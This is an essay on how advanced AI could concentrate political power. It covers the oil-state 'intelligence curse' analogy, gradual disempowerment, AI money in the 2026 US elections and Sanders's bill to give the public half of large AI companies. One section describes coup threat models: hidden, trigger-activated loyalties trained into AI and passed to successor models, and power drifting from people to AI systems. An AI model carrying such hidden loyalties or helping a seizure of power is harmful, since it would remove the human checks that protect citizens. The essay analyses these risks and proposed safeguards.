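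AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to educate its citizens. Suppose, hypothetically, that educating a child costs the government $150,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $1 million. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $300,000, twice what it spent. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $200,000, the government gets back only $60,000. It might still fund schools because voters want them or because education is good in itself, but it would no longer profit from doing so.

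To tell whether this is happening, Drago and Laine also suggest watching whether the share of government revenue from corporate taxes rises towards the share that Norway and Saudi Arabia get from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. The United States is far below the oil states' level. Corporate tax brought in about 11% of federal revenue in 2024, while personal income and payroll taxes brought in about 84%. For corporate tax to reach 30% of federal revenue with other taxes unchanged, companies would have to pay about $1.9 trillion a year. At the current 21% rate, that would take about $9 trillion in taxable profit. If falling wages cut other taxes by half, half as much profit would be enough.

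The differences between AI and oil mostly make the problem worse. Oil eventually runs out, so oil states have some reason to train their people for other work. They also still need people to run the wells, the offices and the army. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to remove both the reason to train people and the need for their work.

Oil states usually own their oil, whereas private companies own most AI. If taxpayers gain influence because the state needs their money, AI companies should gain influence as workers lose it. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar expects that governments relying on huge AI companies for revenue would mostly serve those companies' interests. In June 2026 the American government could shut off Anthropic's best models partly because it got hardly any of its revenue from them. It would be much slower to do so if taxes from a few such companies paid for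 its army and pensions.

### When the economy, culture and state all need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), of which public revenue is only one part. They distinguish two ways people keep large institutions serving their interests. Explicit control includes votes, boycotts and strikes. Implicit control exists because institutions don't work without people. A state that let its workers starve would lose its economy and army, whatever its constitution allowed. People hardly notice implicit control because they have never lived without it.

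AI would weaken people's influence in the economy first. Companies that insisted on human workers and managers would lose business to those that didn't, so people would earn less, buy less and have less say in what the economy produces. In culture, songs, beliefs and political movements have always needed human followers, and movements that destroyed their followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if they destroyed their human followers. The state would then need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states' need for these people was a major reason governments became more responsive to their citizens.

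These changes reinforce one another. Voters might push for laws that protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeed, they can automate more and have more money to spend on influence.

All of this could happen without anyone planning it, and the owners of AI may lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues worry that power could pass from people in general to AI, as well as from the many to the few, because companies could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that no human actually directs the companies. This argument is harder to test than the one about oil, because no past economy, culture or state has done without people. Oil states can at best test the part about government, and even they employ many officials and soldiers.

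### Seizing power without willing soldiers

Both of those processes are slow. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about sudden seizures of power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines in the unit's place might have obeyed.

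Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state could insist on military AI that puts his orders above the law, perhaps during a crisis when there is little time to argue. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to systems they help build, including ones the army later buys. A few insiders could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a takeover. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

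After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, disobedient officials and eventually his own allies. This would make him more secure than any past dictator. AI differs most from oil here, because an oil state's soldiers can still change sides even if they are well paid.

The scenario depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on armies and governments giving it real authority. Researchers have built models that hide a trained goal until a signal triggers it, so secret loyalty is technically possible, but nobody has shown that it could survive several generations of models and careful military testing. Forethought recommends outside checks for hidden loyalties, AI that refuses to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no one person controls enough of it. Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to supply the Pentagon with AI for fully autonomous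 weapons was a similar, human check, but a refusal like this can't keep the military from getting such AI if another developer agrees to supply it.

### Whether votes can outlast economic need

Norway is the obvious counterexample, since its voters kept control of a government that suddenly had enormous income from oil. Drago and Laine accept the example, and cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They point out that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. Most of the world therefore has reason to worry, though established democracies have less. But the Norwegian example is limited, because the state still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs Norwegians to work.

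Pensioners are a closer parallel to citizens whose work the government does not need. Most of them do no paid work and cost the government a lot, yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. After winning re-election in 2004, President George W. Bush could not get even his own party to vote on moving part of Social Security into private accounts. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. Votes and organisation evidently give people a lot of political influence, even when nobody needs their work.

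Pensioners keep their political influence without working, but they live in a state that needs nearly everyone else. A government that cancelled elections to save money on pensions would also face furious workers, soldiers and taxpayers, many of them with elderly parents. The example of pensioners therefore doesn't show that a whole population could keep its influence without working.

Being useful doesn't guarantee influence either. Foreigners do most of the work in the United Arab Emirates, but they cannot vote. The government can deport those who protest, and employers can easily replace them. The table lists several such cases, and its entries are rough judgements.

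| Group | Does the state need their work? | Material comfort | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian workers | Yes | High | High |
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Mostly not | Fairly high | High |
| Saudi citizens | Partly | Fairly high | Very low |
| Foreign workers in the UAE | Yes | Varies widely | Almost none |
| Most people in Equatorial Guinea | Very little | Low | Very low |

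In these cases, influence is tied much more closely to the right to vote in fair elections than to useful work. Drago and Laine answer that voting rights themselves depend on economic and military need in the long run. They give the example of ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron later allowed whole armies of ordinary men to carry good weapons, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. This is a reasonable account of a change that took centuries, but it is little help in estimating how long an existing democracy could last once its government no longer needed its citizens' work, which is what matters to people alive today.

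In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say may organise, and politicians may see an advantage in joining them. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which billions of people lose their influence without resisting, but it doesn't establish whether they would succeed. That probably depends most on timing, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy still depends on the strikers.

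### Whether divided owners would protect everyone else

Power could also stay spread out because AI's owners compete, and each leading company has good reason to stop the others from taking over the government. Hadshar notes that most powerful people stand to lose if one small group gains control. Leads in AI hacking ability have also been short, which makes it harder for one company to keep that ability to itself. But *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, warns that as hacking abilities spread, smaller groups could disrupt a country at a critical moment.

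Rivalry among owners helps other people only if the owners need their support. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outdo the Liberals, because votes decided which party governed. If AI companies settled their disputes through money, courts and private deals with officials, ordinary people would have no say even if there were many companies.

### Comfort without influence

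Many people would accept less political influence if they could live well. Hadshar thinks that AI could, if the people in charge allowed it, make most people materially far better off than today's richest while leaving them politically powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's future, which could happen even if people remained prosperous.

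Oil states show how much citizens' welfare depends on the ruler when the government does not need their work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat governed each country throughout that time. In Oman, the number of children who died per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. *The Intelligence Curse* takes these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil tend to build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's ruler faced a rebellion in the south when he came to power in 1970.

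Drago and Laine doubt that such arrangements would last under advanced AI, because a ruler with cheap surveillance and autonomous drones would not need to fear a revolt. Oman's welfare state lasted for decades after its rebellion ended, so a government can remain generous after the original threat has gone. Still, Omanis could not have forced their government to continue. Hadshar considers the more hopeful possibility that a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, but doesn't find it very convincing.

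Even a fairly generous autocracy can raise taxes or cut benefits without its citizens' consent. In 2020, when oil prices collapsed, Saudi Arabia raised its sales tax from 5% to 15% and stopped a monthly cost-of-living payment to state employees. Saudis could not vote their government out at the next election, as Norwegians could have if theirs had done the same.

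## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

American voters, like Norwegians, can remove their government, but AI's owners could weaken that check without touching the right to vote if their money decided who won. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI groups spent heavily. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The total covers spending by groups trying to shape AI policy, not what campaigns of all kinds spent on advertisements made with AI.

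### Who gave the money

Most of AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override stricter state laws. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Those gifts make up 93% of the $80.8 million listed for the group in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the technology writer Molly White builds from Federal Election Commission filings. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the only contribution it received in the first three months of the year was $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

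The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction matters less than it appears to, because if a group plans to spend on both public education and campaigns, a donor who pays for the education frees the group's other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to one of the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

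Voters cannot see where all the money came from. Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. Such nonprofits can run ads about a candidate without naming their donors if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", according to NOTUS. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than the filings show, so the $79 million is probably well below what AI groups spent on politics.

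Critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. Anthropic replies that good regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself. Its transparency proposals would apply to Anthropic too, but the company also supports tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which would mostly hurt its competitors.

### Alex Bores's primary in New York

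Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of its spending on candidates. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts his side's total at about $19 million, including money from other groups that favour regulation.

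Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Rogelberg reports that Lasher had been the favourite. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the state's governor backed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Because Lasher had these advantages, his win doesn't show that the attacks on Bores worked or that the $19 million of support for Bores was wasted.

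The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. A poll that Public First Action released in March put him at 20%, a point ahead of Lasher, but Leading the Future's poll gave a very different result, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Calvin has an interest in this explanation, though he also notes that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat.

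Leading the Future gained little from the result, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The group had spent $8.2 million to help replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars of attacks. If that legislator decides not to write the bill, the spending has worked in a way that election results won't show.

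### What the groups won and lost

The table shows the results of eight of the more competitive contests. Some of the money went to primary campaigns, but the results are from the general election in every contest except New York's.

| Contest | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2m against Bores | $15.0m for Bores | Bores lost |
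| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2m for Graham (R) | None | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $0.3m for Moskowitz (D) | $0.9m for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $0.6m for Flint (R) | None | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $0.5m for Buckhout (R) | None | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | None | $0.6m against Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | None | $1.0m for Marques (R) | Marques lost |
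| Nebraska, Senate | None | $0.3m for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Each network was on the winning side twice and the losing side three times. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more. By its count, crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided.

The groups did much better in primaries, where crypto and AI spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (White, *Election results*). But a group can easily get a high success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a success rate of about 92% this year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the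 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races would expect to win 83 of the 92, one fewer than Fairshake won.

AI groups mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published five days before the vote, that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in late October. Campaign-finance specialists told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

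### Whether money decides elections

Funded candidates would win more often even if the money had no effect, because donors like to back likely winners and strong candidates attract both money and votes. Losses are just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and Democrats won control of Congress in November, so some of the candidates it supported would probably have lost whatever it spent.

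Researchers have found ways around this problem. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their strengths stayed much the same while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, worth more than twice that today, won a candidate only about a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as letters and visits. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom people chose in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

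AI groups therefore put most of their money where it was most likely to work. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge. The pattern may also explain a partial exception to billionaires' losses that night. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and two very rich candidates lost their own races, but a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing.

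Money can also buy influence without changing votes. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices to meet with local supporters. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the supporters were donors.

The sums so far are tiny compared with what owners have gained from the AI boom. All AI super PACs together spent about 0.005% of Anthropic's value when it went public. One election at this level of spending isn't enough to predict the effect of spending 100 times as much, but Leading the Future had money left over, so it evidently wasn't short of funds in 2026.

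### The attempt to override state AI laws

The clearest test of the money's influence is whether the industry gets the laws it wants. Congress has passed few rules for AI, so states have written their own. Leading the Future's main aim is to override those state laws. In July 2025, before the group existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block enforcement that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but the attempt failed.

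In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In early December the state laws still stood. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in place after the election, though the election could lead to a federal standard.

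Opponents of state laws had more success with the president. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Greg and Anna Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, but the gift does not explain the policy, because Trump's allies were already trying to block state laws before it. The order also cannot override state laws as an act of Congress could. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June.

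Lobbying costs much less than campaigning. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, reported about $26 million. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was about eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying. Lobbying may still achieve more per dollar, because few voters follow the details of legislation.

The crypto industry's experience suggests that campaign spending can later help an industry get laws it wants. The industry spent heavily in 2024, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law it wanted on stablecoins (digital money tied to the dollar), with votes from both parties. The president wanted the law too, so the money may not have been decisive. White argues that Fairshake's influence depends on politicians' fear of it. This year crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat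 they had helped defeat in 2024, out of the Senate, but he won.

### Rival owners and hostile voters

The owners of AI are politically divided. Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides in Manhattan, and their networks also backed opposing candidates in Florida. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws. This rivalry makes it harder for any one company to get its way, but it gives other people only a limited choice. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina, less than a thirtieth of what AI groups spent on Bores's primary. Neither big network's main aims include taxing AI companies or giving the public shares in them.

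Public opinion has probably restrained the industry more. In a September CNN poll, over 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). But people don't always vote on their concerns, and an industry can often get its way on an issue that most voters ignore. AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, Rogelberg reported in June.

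Data centres are harder to ignore, because they take up land and use local power and water. In South Carolina, the industry's support for Darline Graham gave her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, something to campaign against. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 percentage points. On the same day, voters around the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These voters owned no AI, but they could deny its owners permission to build. Their power is mostly local, though, since a company that loses one site can look for another in a different county or country.

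## The bill to give the American public half of the largest AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to put half the shares of every large AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for the public. He wants Americans to have a share of the companies' profits and a say over their AI, neither of which voters get by keeping a data centre out of their county. The idea resembles universal basic capital, the policy that Growiec and colleagues ranked best, except that the government would hold the shares instead of individuals.

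### How companies would hand over half their shares

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI. AI here includes data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations, roughly half of what GPT-4 probably needed. Nvidia and Amazon would therefore owe the tax, as would OpenAI and Anthropic.

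Each company would issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to the Treasury. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

A company would also have to give the fund a share for every new share it later sold to an investor or gave to an employee, even though Sanders calls the tax one-time. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to bring the government's stake to about 60%. A company that moved abroad would usually still owe the tax if it kept most of its shareholders or its American managers.

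Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI. Amazon, for example, would have to separate its AI data centres from its shops, and only the AI company would owe the tax. No business outside AI could own part of an AI company, so Microsoft's office-software business could not keep a stake in OpenAI. Read literally, this rule might stop an insurance company from holding AI shares, which is probably unintended. The 90-day deadline is very short. eBay took nearly ten months to separate from PayPal, and those two businesses were much easier to tell apart.

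### Whether the fund could pay everyone $1,000

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

Finding $350 billion in cash each year is harder. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own half of companies worth $14 trillion in total, and the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

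Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made about $500 billion in profit in 2025, based on each company's nearest financial year. That includes profits from advertising, shopping and office software, which the fund would not share in. Profits have grown quickly since, especially Nvidia's, but these companies also need cash to build AI infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on it in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), and AI investment in the United States was on track to reach nearly $600 billion in 2026.

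Many AI companies are unprofitable, as Sanders acknowledged, so they have no profits to distribute. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Large American companies on average pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, enough for about $205 a person.

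The fund could make up the difference by selling shares, but this would shrink its stake. If it sold a twentieth of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell shares at all, but the bill provides only that payouts may not require a sale. Either way, Sanders wants the fund to keep its votes, and relying more on dividends to do so would reduce the payouts it can promise.

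His office also claims that if AI companies lose value, they would bear the losses and not the government. The government would not have paid for the shares, but if their value halved, the 5% payout would halve too.

Alaska shows that a government can cut such a payout even when the money is there. Its Permanent Fund has invested part of the state's oil income since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion and the 2026 dividend at $1,200, down from more than $3,200 in 2022. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to it unless the legislature approved the money.

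Alaska now limits what it takes from the fund to about 5% a year, the same rate as in Sanders's bill. For a $91 billion fund, that is about $4.6 billion. Paying $1,200 each to a little over 600,000 people costs about $750 million, and most of the rest helps run the state government.

Sanders's fund would work in a similar way. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the 5%, and Congress could choose health care, education or housing instead of cash, so the bill does not provide the guarantee that Sanders's office describes. If Congress gave residents about a sixth of the money in cash, as Alaska does, each American would get $170. Spending the rest on services might still be a good use of it, because a poor family may need health insurance more than a cheque.

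Unlike Alaska's fund, which invests in many industries, Sanders's would hold only shares in AI companies. That makes it a risky savings plan but fairly good insurance against losing work to AI. If AI replaced many workers and its owners collected the income, the payments would grow just when people needed them. If AI companies earned less than investors expected, and their shares crashed and caused a recession, people would lose their payments and perhaps their jobs.

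### Whether half the shares are the public's to take

Shareholders would surely sue if the bill became law, and the Congressional Research Service expects that they or the companies may challenge it. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property for public use, but not when it taxes them. Sanders's bill calls the transfer an excise tax, but a court might decide that taking half of particular companies is a seizure of property that requires compensation.

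Sanders's moral argument is that AI companies took property first. He writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that they trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this shared knowledge to Norway's and Alaska's oil. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil.

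Sanders has a reasonable case for making the laboratories pay something, but that case doesn't show why they should pay half. It also applies poorly to Nvidia, which designs chips. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in October 2025, more than a third of the $14 trillion Sanders is counting on.

Most of the cost would fall on rich people, because they own most of the shares. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up over 40% of the S&P 500. If a household's shares match that index and those companies do nothing but AI, the tax would cost it a fifth of its holdings. This overstates the loss, since most of the eight have other businesses. The table applies that fraction to the average holdings given earlier, which leave out workplace retirement accounts. An average household of two and a half people would receive about $2,500 a year if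 Congress paid out the full 5% in cash.

| Households by wealth | Average shares and funds | One-time loss | Years of payments to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $9,000 | $1,800 | Under 1 |
| Next 40% | $130,000 | $26,000 | About 10 |
| Next 9% | $1.7 million | $340,000 | About 135 |
| Top 1% | $21 million | $4.2 million | Over 1,600 |

Ordinary dividends would support a payment of $205 a person. At that rate, the bottom half would need three and a half years and the next 40% about half a century. So the bill would help the poorest half of households under almost any assumption, but whether it helped the middle class would depend heavily on how much the companies paid out.

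### What it would do to investment

A surprise tax on existing shares can't discourage investments people have already made. Economists sometimes favour such taxes for that reason, provided investors believe they won't be repeated. Investors could not believe that under this bill, because every new AI company would owe half its shares soon after its sales passed $200 million.

If investors valued a start-up with $199 million in sales at $4 billion, another $2 million of sales would trigger the tax and cost its owners $2 billion. The owners would have a strong reason to turn customers away. They couldn't avoid the tax by splitting the company in two, because the bill counts businesses under common control together. A tax that rose gradually with size would avoid this problem.

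Raising money by selling shares would also become expensive for a company's private owners. If a company worth $90 billion sold $10 billion of new shares, it would be worth $100 billion. The fund would still own half, so its stake would rise from $45 billion to $50 billion at no cost to it. The new investors would hold $10 billion, leaving the earlier private owners with $40 billion, $5 billion less than before. Companies would borrow instead where they could, which would make a crash more dangerous. Laboratories that lose money every year would suffer most, because they depend on selling new shares.

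Sanders might accept some drop in investment, and even partly want it, because his office argues that Americans need to be able to slow AI down. But a tax of this kind would slow useful projects as well as dangerous ones, and it would not slow Chinese companies. People who fear that AI is moving too fast would do better to regulate the dangerous parts directly.

### Who would use the votes

The fund would get half of each class of shares, including any that give founders extra votes. Sanders says this would give it the power to block harmful decisions and equal representation on each company's board. In a company with many small shareholders, the fund's power would be closer to control. If four-fifths of the other shares were voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%.

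A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast those votes and choose the fund's directors. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The $7 trillion estimate is based on the prices investors pay for companies that try to make money, so the shares would probably be worth less once the commission took over.

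The president would choose seven commissioners, four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own AI shares and would have to publish their votes every quarter. These are decent protections, but when one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would write every list and could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

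The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies with similar protection while the members' lawsuits continued.

The bill could give a president more control over AI companies. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government could blacklist the company but could not make it supply AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A commission with half the votes might have replaced the directors who supported the company's refusal. Sanders's bill would move power from a few company founders to officials whom voters can eventually replace, which is an improvement while elections work. It would be a serious danger under a president who wanted to avoid the next election, because the same few people would have influence over every leading American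 AI laboratory, chip designer and data-centre company.

Norway gets the income without this power. Its fund, which Sanders values at more than $2 trillion, invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a company. The central bank manages it under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which would be about $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 per Norwegian. This money goes into the ordinary budget, not to citizens as cheques. An American fund could also earn income without control by holding non-voting shares. That would remove the best argument against Sanders's plan, but it would also give up the control he wants.

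### A government that profits from what it regulates

DeHaven mainly objects that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them. It also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and sometimes sues them. The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, expects government shareholders to protect established companies from competition. This worry applies to Sanders's fund too, because an owner of half of every competitor earns more when they all charge high prices, even though the fund's rules forbid the commission to coordinate rival companies.

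Payments to the public could make the conflict worse. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, each American's payment would fall by about $100 a year. A politician could then campaign against the rule by promising people their $100 back.

Norway has already faced a mild version of this. Its fund sells shares in companies that violate its ethical rules, and by 2025 it risked having to sell its shares in large American technology companies because of their work for Israel. That November, parliament suspended sales under the rules while it reviewed them. Norway owned only a small percentage of each company and had no responsibility for regulating them.

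The Decoder suggests that the government might use taxpayers' money to rescue a failing AI company, because it would have more reason to do so if it owned shares. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for rescues, but Congress could still pay for one from the general budget.

Even without public shares, the US government has reasons to favour AI companies. It collects tax from them, relies on them for defence and meets their lobbyists, and politicians take campaign money from their owners. Public shares would add one more reason. How much that matters depends partly on what the public gets in exchange, and a government that received very little money could still take on the conflict of interest.

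### What foreigners would lose

Sanders's argument about shared knowledge also applies to people in other countries. Kenyan journalists and Brazilian songwriters contributed to the training data too, but only Americans would receive payments. Foreign shareholders, including Abu Dhabi's MGX and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in most large American technology companies, would lose half of their claims.

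Dividing $350 billion among everyone in the world would give each person about $43. American voters are unlikely to support that, and Congress is accountable only to them. Other governments could tax the use of AI in their countries or set up their own funds, but few have large AI companies whose shares they could take. Britain's new state fund for AI start-ups has £500 million, about a ten-thousandth of what Sanders hopes to collect.

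### Rival plans

In 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. It did not specify who would put in the money. By July the company was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman has suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. If all the companies in Sanders's $14 trillion total gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $100.

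OpenAI could gain a good deal from such a gift. Tech Policy Press argues that a stake of 1%, 2% or 5% could serve as "political insurance", and that any public stake should come with no protection from antitrust law, liability or safety rules. That condition seems essential, because a 5% stake is too small to control a company but large enough to make officials hesitate to harm it.

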